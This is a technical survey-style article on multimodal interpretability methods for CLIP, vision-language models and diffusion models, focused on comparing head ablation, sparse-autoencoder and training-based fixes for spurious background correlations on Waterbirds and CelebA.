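# Applications of multimodal interpretability: spurious correlations, segmentation, hallucinations, model editing, safety and controllable image generation

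## Multimodal models and the methods for reading and changing their internals

Multimodal interpretability studies models that handle images and text together, to find which parts of the network carry which information and how that information reaches the output. The field took most of its methods from earlier work on language models. Researchers have since used its findings to make image classifiers rely less on misleading backgrounds, outline objects in photographs, detect captions that mention things absent from the picture, and remove artists' styles from image generators. Some of these applications clearly depend on understanding the network's internals, but this is less clear for others, where a cruder method might have worked as well.

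### Three families of models

Nearly all of this work concerns one of three model families: CLIP and similar models, vision-language models, or text-to-image diffusion models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) organises its review of the field around the same three.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders that turn images and text into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the N real pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched combinations (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023).

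Take a photograph of a duck on a pond. In the version of CLIP that interpretability researchers mostly study, the image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the photograph into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. It also puts in one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and will end up holding the summary of the whole image. All these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. Neither block overwrites what came before. As Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it, leaving out a normalisation term, layer *l* computes

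$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}.$$

The running total Z is the residual stream. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix that maps it into the space shared with text. To classify the photograph, the model uses its text encoder to convert "An image of a duck", "An image of a dog" and so on into vectors, then picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model on that list of classes.

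An attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights for every other position that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of those positions' vectors. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models, separates the roles of a head's matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head draws information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. In CLIP, the class token collects information from the image patches through these heads.

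A vision-language model (VLM) such as LLaVA takes the same photograph and a question, such as "What bird is this?", and answers in words. An image encoder processes the photograph first. This is very often CLIP's encoder, which *Sparse CLIP* (2026) calls arguably the default choice. A bridge module then converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model receives for words. In LLaVA the bridge is a few MLP layers; other models use a small transformer, the Q-former. The language model takes the converted vectors along with the words of the question and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A wrong answer can therefore start in the encoder, in the bridge, or in the language model, which has learned from text alone which objects tend to go together.

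Diffusion models can generate pictures from text. Given the prompt "a red car beside a white horse", a text encoder (CLIP's, in the early versions of Stable Diffusion) turns the words into vectors. The picture starts as random noise. A denoising network, trained to predict the noise added to real images, estimates the noise in the current picture, removes some of it, and repeats. The prompt guides this process through cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention except that the queries come from positions in the image and the keys and values come from the words. Each part of the picture receives a weighted mixture of information from the prompt, and the weights for "horse" form a rough map of where the horse will be.

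In older image generators, the denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion 1 denoises a compressed version of the image, and SD-XL does the same with a larger U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer and processes the prompt with several text encoders, including the language model T5. Most interpretability tools for image generators were developed on U-Nets. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues listed as open research areas cross-attention in diffusion transformers and compositionality (getting objects, attributes and relations right) in newer generators such as Flux.

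### Methods for reading a model

An activation is the vector of numbers that part of a network produces for a given input. Most methods for reading a model's internals interpret its activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, for example whether the image contains a dog. In its simplest form it learns one direction *w*, takes the dot product of *w* with the activation *h*, and converts the result into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not that the model uses it. Probes also need labelled examples, and each property needs a separate probe at each layer.

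The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies activations from a language model's earlier layers by the output matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores over the vocabulary. The results are often readable because the residual stream is a running sum. For example, researchers can watch the score for "duck" rise through the layers. In a VLM, they can also apply the logit lens at image patch positions.

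Causal tracing goes beyond correlation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe it for language models. The researcher runs the model normally on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and stores all the activations. A second run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and in their example the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. Further runs repeat the noisy input but paste in a stored activation (in practice, activations from several neighbouring layers) at one position. The tracing effect is

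$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy input, restored activation}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy input}).$$

A large value marks a place where the restored activation carries the missing fact.

Decomposition into components uses the running sum more directly. CLIP's final image vector is the sum of separate contributions, so researchers can split it by layer, head and patch, and compare each piece with text. Gandelsman and colleagues found late-layer heads whose output varies mainly with colour, shape or the number of objects in the image.

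Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find better ones by rewriting each activation *x* as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero, and each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active features. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has entries. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov,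 Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Researchers have extended several interpretability methods from language models to multimodal models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied methods for finding circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers isolate in language models, to vision-language models (VLMs). *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) cites earlier work that had already isolated subnetworks for particular concepts. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025), a position paper, therefore went too far in arguing that multimodal models have no analogue of circuits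 because one modality influences the other along diffuse pathways. By October 2026, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been widely applied to CLIP, and causal tracing had been applied to VLMs and, more recently, video models, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026).

### Methods for changing a model

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many images, to see what the model does without it. The average is usually the fairer choice, since zero may be a value the rest of the network never receives in normal use. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of every MLP in a CLIP ViT-L-14 model with their averages, and the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the last four attention layers reduced accuracy drastically. Ablation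 can be used to study what a component does, as here, or to improve a model by removing the effect of a harmful component.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The usual method adds a multiple of a direction *w* to an activation *h*, h → h + αw. A common choice for *w* is the average activation on examples that show some property minus the average on examples that don't. Another method sets one SAE feature's activation to a chosen value, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct from the original activation, so that nothing else changes. VLM steering often changes activations in the language model, after the bridge, as in *SteerVLM* (2025).

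A weight edit changes the network permanently. ROME, an editing method for language models, changes a single matrix in one MLP layer so that the model completes "The Space Needle is in" differently. Similar methods edit image generators, and some compute the new weights directly from a formula, without any training. Hase and colleagues score an edit by whether the new answer appears, whether it also appears when the prompt is reworded, and whether answers about similar subjects stay the same.

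### From a finding to a tool

To apply interpretability, researchers locate something inside the model, act on it, and measure performance on a task that people care about for its own sake. Acting can mean ablating, steering or editing. It can also mean using the reading directly, as when a detector turns an internal score into a warning or a segmenter turns per-patch contributions into an outline. Zhang and colleagues give the same sequence in their title and use it to sort over 200 papers.

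Finding that one CLIP head tracks shapes, on its own, only helps us understand the model. The finding becomes part of an application when someone uses the heads' roles to decide which heads to switch off, and measures the result. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, and raised accuracy from 48% to 73% on the group of images that the model classified least accurately.

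In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) define actions as decisions people make in response to an insight and "that would not have been taken otherwise". A fix that an engineer would have reached anyway by trial and error doesn't count. They don't dismiss exploratory work, and cite a 2021 account of MLPs as a kind of key-value memory, which included no specific recommendation for action but later became a starting point for model editing.

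The survey by Lin and colleagues lists what the field counted as its applications in early 2025. These were in-context learning (compressing the examples in a long prompt into a few stored activations), model editing, detecting and mitigating hallucinations, safety and privacy, and compositionality. A last category covers controlled image generation and editing, zero-shot segmentation, and the removal of spurious correlations. Lin and colleagues judged hallucination mitigation and model editing underdeveloped compared with the same work on language models. They found no reliable benchmark for hallucination detection, and described large batches and long sequences of edits as barely explored. They also observed that steering in multimodal models still relied largely on fine-tuning (further training).

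The survey's list of applications includes work that doesn't depend on interpretability. Much of the privacy discussion is about attacks on training data and requires no findings about a model's internals, and the survey itself notes that one of the editing benchmarks it cites tests methods that make no use of mechanistic insight. A task's inclusion on the list shows that it has been linked to interpretability, but is little evidence of whether interpretability helped with it.

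### Five checks

Five questions go further towards settling that:

1. Does acting on random components, or on components elsewhere in the network, do as well?
2. Does a simple heuristic, or a method with no access to the internals, do as well?
3. Does the best trained method do better?
4. What else gets worse?
5. Does the gain hold on another dataset and another model?

Asking about random components is useful because plausible locations can turn out not to matter. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited each fact with ROME at various layers. Edits did not work best where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. ROME scored 99% on average at its usual layer, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the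 last. Tracing may well show where the information is, but it did not help identify which layer to edit.

In a similar test of SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues trained versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on language-model activations. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The constraint allowed some learning, since a direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8. Even so, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

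Methods that don't use a model's internals often compete well with those that do. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models and Unlocking New Applications with It*, Basu (2025) found that attention signals from the middle layers of models like LLaVA can predict whether an answer will be correct, but that the model's confidence, read from its output probabilities, is a more reliable predictor.

The obvious alternative to steering a model through its internals is to prompt it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making the language models Gemma-2-2B and 9B work a given concept into their replies, using 500 concepts for each of the four layers they tested. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison underestimated SAEs. They used labelled data to choose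 features, tuned the strength for each one, and came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. Their results still fell short of prompting, though they call that baseline arguably unfair because these models were trained to follow instructions. That may be true, but it makes no difference to a user who only wants the behaviour. Needing labelled data also removes much of the advantage of SAEs over fine-tuning, which needs it too.

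Orgad and colleagues call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve", and ask for prompting and fine-tuning as standard baselines. A method that is less accurate than the best trained method may still be worth having if it needs less compute, needs no labels, or makes changes that can be undone, but each of these advantages needs its own evidence.

A good score on the main metric can hide side effects. A captioning model that mentions fewer objects will also mention fewer false ones, and an image generator that has lost one painter's style may draw others badly. AxBench reduces this risk by taking the harmonic mean of three scores, which measure whether the concept is present, whether the reply follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. Failure on any one of them therefore gives a low overall score.

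The last check matters a good deal for multimodal work, where many results rest on one small open model. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) tested several ways of steering attention heads in three recent VLMs, on questions about directional relations between objects. Shift steering, an established technique, was ineffective in all three. The newer projective method beat it by 7.6 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) on Gemma and 6.5 on Ministral, but by only 2.2 on InternVL. Even broad tests like this can rarely include the strongest commercial models, because most of these methods need direct access to weights and activations, which outsiders seldom have.

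## Removing spurious correlations from image classifiers

Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a classifier can score well on ducks by recognising ponds. The fault only appears when the duck is somewhere else, such as on a lawn. Several research groups have tried to correct such errors in CLIP by finding the parts of the image encoder that represent the background and switching them off, or by strengthening the parts that represent the bird.

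### Spurious cues and useful context

Let *y* be the class of an image and *a* some other property of it, such as the background. The two are correlated in the training data if P(y | a) differs from P(y). The correlation is spurious if *a* does not affect which class is correct. For example, a correlation between ducks and ponds is spurious because replacing the pond in a photo of a duck with a lawn does not change the correct class.

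A spurious cue can still be helpful. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out that connecting seagulls with the sea may help a model recognise seagulls in ordinary photographs, and they call spuriousness subjective. "Subjective" may be too strong, since whether a cue counts as spurious has a fairly definite answer once we know where the classifier will be used. The background is useful context if birds and backgrounds will appear together there as they did in training. It becomes a problem if the correlation will weaken or reverse, or if mistakes on unusual combinations are especially serious.

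Average accuracy can hide this problem, because unusual combinations are rare. Researchers therefore sort the test images into groups by *a* and *y* and report the accuracy on the worst one:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(a,\,y)} P(\hat{y} = y \mid a, y),$$

where ŷ is the model's answer.

The standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues created in 2019 by pasting photos of birds onto land or water backgrounds from another collection. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and both kinds appear on both backgrounds, which makes four groups. In the standard training set 95% of the birds match their background, but in the test set only half do. Zero-shot CLIP never trains on these images, so any bias it shows comes from the internet pictures and captions it learned from.

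### Splitting the image vector into heads and patches

Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, Gandelsman and colleagues can write CLIP's image vector as a sum:

$$M(I) = P\,[Z^{0}]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{\mathrm{cls}}.$$

Here *P* maps the class token (cls) into the space shared with text. Each attention term is itself a sum over the layer's *H* heads and over the positions *i* that the class token reads from, which are the *N* patches and the class token itself:

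$$[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

The number α is the attention weight on position *i*, and the matrix W_VO determines what the head passes on from that position. Multiplying one of these terms by *P* gives c_{i,l,h}, the contribution of one position through one head in one layer. Summing the contributions over positions gives a vector for each head, while summing them over heads and layers instead gives a vector for each patch, which is useful for segmentation.

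Scores split in the same way. CLIP's score for "waterbird" minus its score for "landbird" is the inner product of the image vector with the difference between the two text vectors, so every head adds or subtracts a definite amount. CLIP also divides both scores by the length of the image vector, which doesn't change which class scores higher. To account for the normalisation step before *P*, Gandelsman and colleagues compute its mean and standard deviation for each image, absorb the scaling into *P*, and share the remaining constant equally among the contributions.

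These are direct contributions only. An early head also affects what later heads read, and the sum credits that influence to the later heads.

### Labelling heads with text

Since the last four attention layers make most of the direct contributions, Gandelsman and colleagues had 64 heads to examine in ViT-L, 16 per layer. Their algorithm, TextSpan, looks for a short list of sentences that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output:

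1. Run the model on *K* images and stack the head's *K* output vectors as the rows of a matrix *C*.
2. Encode a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder and project them onto the space that the head's outputs span. Call the resulting matrix *R*.
3. Compute D = RCᵀ, the inner product of every sentence with every output, and pick the sentence whose values vary most across the images.
4. Remove the component along that sentence from every row of *C* and *R*, so that the next sentence has to account for something new.
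5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has *m* sentences.

This resembles principal component analysis, except that every direction has to come from a sentence in the pool. The pool held 3,498 image descriptions from ChatGPT, including extra ones the researchers requested after noticing patterns such as colours and letters. To check that the lists captured what the heads do, they projected each late head's output onto its own 60 sentences and replaced every other part of the model's sum with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Pools of common English words or random directions did worse.

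Some of the lists are easy to label. One head's top sentences include "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", and another head's mention Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Other lists have no clear theme, such as the one for a head in layer 20 that mixes Samoa, "Urban nostalgia" and the letter K. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, may work only in combination with others, or may respond to something missing from the pool.

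### Switching off the location heads

To repair the classifier without retraining, they read the lists, marked every head that seemed to deal with geographical location or scene type, and replaced each marked head's direct contribution with its average value.

An invented example shows why this can work. CLIP classifies an image of a waterbird on land, and each part of the model contributes its score for "waterbird" minus its score for "landbird". A shape head contributes +0.04, a location head −0.07 and the rest of the model +0.01. The total is −0.02, so CLIP answers "landbird". If the location head's average contribution over many images is −0.01, replacing its output with its average changes the total to +0.04 − 0.01 + 0.01 = +0.04, and the answer becomes "waterbird".

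The same step can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Suppose a waterbird on water has an unclear shape, so the shape head contributes −0.02, while the location head contributes +0.07. The ablation lowers the total from +0.06 to −0.02, and the classifier mislabels the image.

Both effects appear in the results of Gandelsman and colleagues, given here as percentages before and after the ablation:

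| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

Switching off location heads raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by 25 points, but switching off random heads also helped. The best of five random sets of ten heads reached 57.7%, so up to ten of the 25 points might not depend on choosing location heads. However, the best of five is a demanding comparison, and the random sets may include some location heads. On ViT-B-16, the location heads beat the best random set by 5.2 points. On ViT-H, the random sets gave no improvement, but switching off the location heads only raised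 worst-group accuracy from 37.2% to 43.3%, so the model still misclassified most waterbirds on land.

After the ablation, accuracy rose in all three models for both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the background lost some of its influence. If the ablation had only made the models more inclined to answer "landbird", accuracy would have risen for landbirds on water but fallen for waterbirds on land.

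### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

Choosing heads by reading through lists takes time, and two readers may choose differently. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, reran the TextSpan procedure and raised worst-group accuracy on ViT-L from 44.5% to 61.8%, a gain of 17 points compared with 25 for Gandelsman and colleagues. Their own method, Locate-Then-Correct, instead chooses heads by comparing the model's right and wrong answers.

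It starts with each head's contribution to the correct class *y* over the other class ȳ, much as in the example above:

$$V^{l,h} = \langle c^{l,h}, M_{\mathrm{text}}(y)\rangle - \langle c^{l,h}, M_{\mathrm{text}}(\bar{y})\rangle.$$

For each image, the method records only the head that contributes most, and a head's share is the fraction of images on which it is that head. Yeo and colleagues compute these shares on mismatched images only, separately for those that CLIP gets wrong and those that it gets right. The background of a mismatched image always favours the wrong class, so an error suggests that the background influenced CLIP more than the bird did, and a correct answer suggests the reverse. Heads with a clearly larger share among the errors count as spurious, and those with a clearly larger share among the correct answers count as target heads. On ViT-L, the method selected one spurious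 head and two target heads.

The correction has two parts. The researchers replace the spurious heads' outputs with their averages, as before. They also ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, encode each pair of contrasting descriptions, and take the normalised difference *u* between the two text vectors. They then change each target head's output *z* to

$$z + u\,\frac{\langle z, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle},$$

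which doubles the part of *z* that lies along *u*. They call this knowledge injection. These are their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Heads chosen by reading TextSpan lists | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Ablating spurious heads only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Knowledge injection only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
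| Both (Locate-Then-Correct) | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Contrastive adapters (trained) | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |

The choice of heads mattered, since the same changes to random heads made all three models worse than unmodified CLIP. Injecting the descriptions into the whole image vector, without first removing anything from it, left ViT-L at 45.2%. Most of the improvement on ViT-L came from strengthening the bird heads. Removing the spurious head, the step closest to the original idea of deleting a bad cue, contributed much less.

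Ortho-Cali, an earlier method, adjusts the text vectors of the class names so that prompts differing only in the background end up close together. It requires no knowledge of CLIP's internals. On ViT-L it came within 1.3 points of Locate-Then-Correct. This gap is smaller than the variation Yeo and colleagues found when they changed the list of bird differences (74.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.9). But Ortho-Cali failed badly on ViT-H.

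Some forms of training did better than either. Contrastive adapters, small networks trained on CLIP's outputs, scored above 83% on every model. JTT, which trains a small classifier with extra weight on the mismatched images, reached 81.6% on ViT-L. A classifier trained without this weighting reached only 62.5%, so ordinary training is not enough. The located heads may be most useful in combination with training, since applying Locate-Then-Correct to the JTT classifier raised its score to 89.6%.

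Gains on natural photographs were much smaller. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass, and the model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds, which raised accuracy in uncommon surroundings from 54.8% to 55.2% on ViT-B, from 66.1% to 66.3% on ViT-L and from 72.7% to 73.8% on ViT-H. The other training-free methods all lowered accuracy, including the TextSpan procedure, which reduced it to 62.5% on ViT-L. The results don't show whether accuracy changed for animals in common surroundings. For each model, the reported gaps between the two sets all imply practically the same accuracy on the common one, so the researchers may have measured it only once, on unmodified CLIP.

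They also tested gender bias, measured as the difference in accuracy between generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. For the ten most biased occupations, Locate-Then-Correct reduced the gap from 74.0 to 10.0 points on ViT-B, from 54.7 to 18.0 on ViT-L and from 67.7 to 27.4 on ViT-H. Changing random heads also reduced it, to 30.5, 35.3 and 33.4 points respectively. The measure may explain part of this, since a classifier that is equally inaccurate for men and women has no gap. Across all occupations, the choice of heads mattered more: on ViT-L, the average gap fell from 12.9 to 9.8 points with the located heads but rose to 14.6 with random ones. Ortho-Cali did slightly better, at 9.2.

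### Heads for the background and heads for the association

Ablating a head may remove the model's knowledge of the background itself, or only the link from the background to the bird. The difference matters if the model must also describe backgrounds correctly. To separate the two, Yeo and colleagues located heads again using background classification as the task, and found different heads. Ablating these new heads sharply reduced CLIP's ability to recognise land and water, while ablating the original heads reduced it much less. The original heads also mattered little when the model had to name both bird and background, as in "a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the original heads encode the association between bird and background, and that the TextSpan procedure mostly removes knowledge of the background itself.

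They supported this by scoring how strongly the words in image captions influenced each set of heads. The background heads responded mainly to habitat words and the target heads to bird words, while the supposed association heads responded to both. The evidence fits their account, but a small drop after ablation could also mean that other heads carry the same information. They found no such separation for gender, where the same heads served both purposes.

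### Features and concepts instead of heads

A head can carry several kinds of information at once, so a finer unit might allow a cleaner cut. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the residual stream at each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They selected every feature *j* whose average activation *f* was higher on images with the cue than on images without it by more than a threshold τ:

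$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cue}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{no cue}}[f_j] + \tau.$$

They then set those features to zero. For each layer, they tuned τ on validation images under two conditions. In the strict condition, they maximized overall and worst-group accuracy together. In the relaxed condition, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% under the strict condition and to 36.6% under the relaxed one. Removing random features, or individual neurons chosen by the same rule, had almost no effect, so the SAE features did isolate something relevant. But the strict gain is only 2.2 percentage points, and it is the best of 36 combinations of layer and SAE. SAEs trained on Waterbirds itself made no difference under the strict condition.

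The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The model had to classify gender, with blond hair as the misleading cue. The more common CelebA task is the reverse, classifying hair colour with gender as the misleading cue, so results from the two are not comparable. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% under the strict condition and to 86.7% under the relaxed one. With single neurons, it reached at most 80.6% under the relaxed condition. The reported percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 images, in which case the strict gain would be six more images classified correctly. The same SAEs were more useful against misleading words written on images.

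Joseph and colleagues suggest that early layers are best for removing diffuse cues such as backgrounds, and later layers for local cues such as hair. The weak Waterbirds result may also have a simpler explanation. They intervene partway through the network, so later layers can still use background information that the SAE features missed. Gandelsman and colleagues changed contributions to the final vector, a change that no later layer can undo.

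Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, edited the final vector and obtained a much larger gain with the same size of model. They decomposed the vectors of many images into 50 directions and rotated these with Varimax, a method from factor analysis that makes each image depend strongly on only a few directions. They then compared the directions with text descriptions to find those that represented backgrounds, and rebuilt the vectors without those directions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 directions gave only 39.0%, so compression alone doesn't explain the improvement. On CelebA, accuracy rose by less than one point, from 74.2% to 75.1%.

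### Why the starting points differ

Baselines differ between papers even for the same architecture. For CLIP ViT-B/32, Zhao and colleagues report a baseline of 38.1% and Joseph and colleagues report 22.4%. For ViT-H, Gandelsman and colleagues report 37.2% and Yeo and colleagues report 50.3%. These differences are larger than some of the improvements the methods achieve.

Several things could be responsible. Models with the same architecture can have different weights, depending on the images they trained on. The wording of the prompt also varies, for example between "An image of a" and "A photo of a". Zero-shot classification is sensitive to such details because the decision depends on a small difference between two scores. If a new prompt slightly raises every "waterbird" score, accuracy falls for landbirds on water and rises for waterbirds on land, so the worst group can change. The worst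 group for Gandelsman and colleagues was landbirds on water with ViT-L and waterbirds on land with ViT-H. Average accuracy is also hard to compare, because some papers weight the four groups by their share of the training set and others count every test image equally.

The safest comparisons are between methods that one team ran on one model with the same prompts. Even within a single paper, the size of a gain depends partly on how much room for improvement there was at the start.

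### Beyond CLIP and beyond zero-shot classification

Other vision transformers also build their output as a running sum, so much of the decomposition applies to them. Text labels are harder to obtain, because a model trained without captions has no text encoder that shares its output space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi address this problem in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024).

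Hakemi and colleagues edited a convolutional model, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They copied the classifier, trained only the copy's last layer to recognise the background, and used its activations and gradients to find the connection most specific to that background. They then changed that connection's weight in the original model by an amount the user can adjust. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2%, slightly above the 92.9% reached by DFR, which retrains the last layer. This is strong evidence that a very small edit can be enough, at least in a classifier trained for the task. Such a model starts from a much better position than zero-shot CLIP, so the result doesn't show that this edit works better than edits to CLIP's heads.

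*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) presents a method that relies on CLIP's vector for a picture being roughly the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. The method doesn't require examining any of CLIP's components. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures and compared each picture's vector with this sum. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, but only 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

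If an image's vector is roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector, then averaging the vectors for one object over many backgrounds should leave the object vector plus a constant. Zaazou and Thomas compute this average for each object, then retrain the image encoder to produce it whatever the background. They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matches its background, so the training data contain no examples where the background is misleading. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's original vectors had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5%, compared with 91.8% for one trained on the retrained encoder's vectors. Zero-shot accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.3% to 72.1%.

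The retraining used birds and backgrounds from the same collections as Waterbirds, which could explain part of the gain. To check this, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control model on the same pictures to predict the class labels in the ordinary way, and it reached 71.4%. The pictures alone therefore account for much of the improvement, and Zaazou and Thomas's training target adds another 20 points.

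It's less clear that the method depends on the discovery about sums. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averages with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the encoder still ignored backgrounds on similar artificial pictures, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%. But its worst-group accuracy fell to 11.7% on real images outside the training distribution. The averages seem to matter because they preserve the original encoder's information about objects. The zero-shot gains don't follow the additivity scores either. SigLIP 2 had a higher additivity score than CLIP, but its worst-group accuracy rose by 8 points, compared with 21 for CLIP. The discovery suggested a good training target, but an engineer could also have found that target by thinking about data augmentation. The retrained encoder also becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, which Zaazou and Thomas accept as a deliberate trade-off.

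### How much the user must already know

All of these methods need someone to suspect the cue in advance, but their other requirements differ. The TextSpan procedure needs no labelled images, only a person who knows that location is misleading and can recognise location heads from their lists of descriptions. Zhao and colleagues' method needs descriptions that separate the target from the background. Joseph and colleagues' method needs labels for the cue on the training images, and group labels on validation images to set the threshold.

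Locate-Then-Correct requires knowing which images are mismatched. In the Waterbirds data that Yeo and colleagues used to locate heads, 240 of the 4,795 images were mismatched. They also tried using CLIP to predict the groups, which removes the need for background labels but still requires naming the possible backgrounds. This worked well on ViT-L (75.5%) and ViT-H (73.7%), but on ViT-B the result fell from 73.3% to 61.8%.

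Hakemi and colleagues list their method as needing no group labels, but the user must still know the cue and have images to train the copied classifier to recognise it. Choosing the strength also requires group labels. Their rule is to stop increasing it when a different group becomes the worst-performing one, which the user can't detect without knowing which images belong to which group.

These requirements make training a more reasonable alternative to editing heads. Anyone with labels for a few hundred mismatched images could use them to train a small classifier on CLIP's outputs, and in Yeo and colleagues' experiments the better methods of this kind performed much better than head editing on ViT-L. Editing heads makes most sense for people who know the spurious cue but have few labels, or who want to leave the model's weights unchanged.

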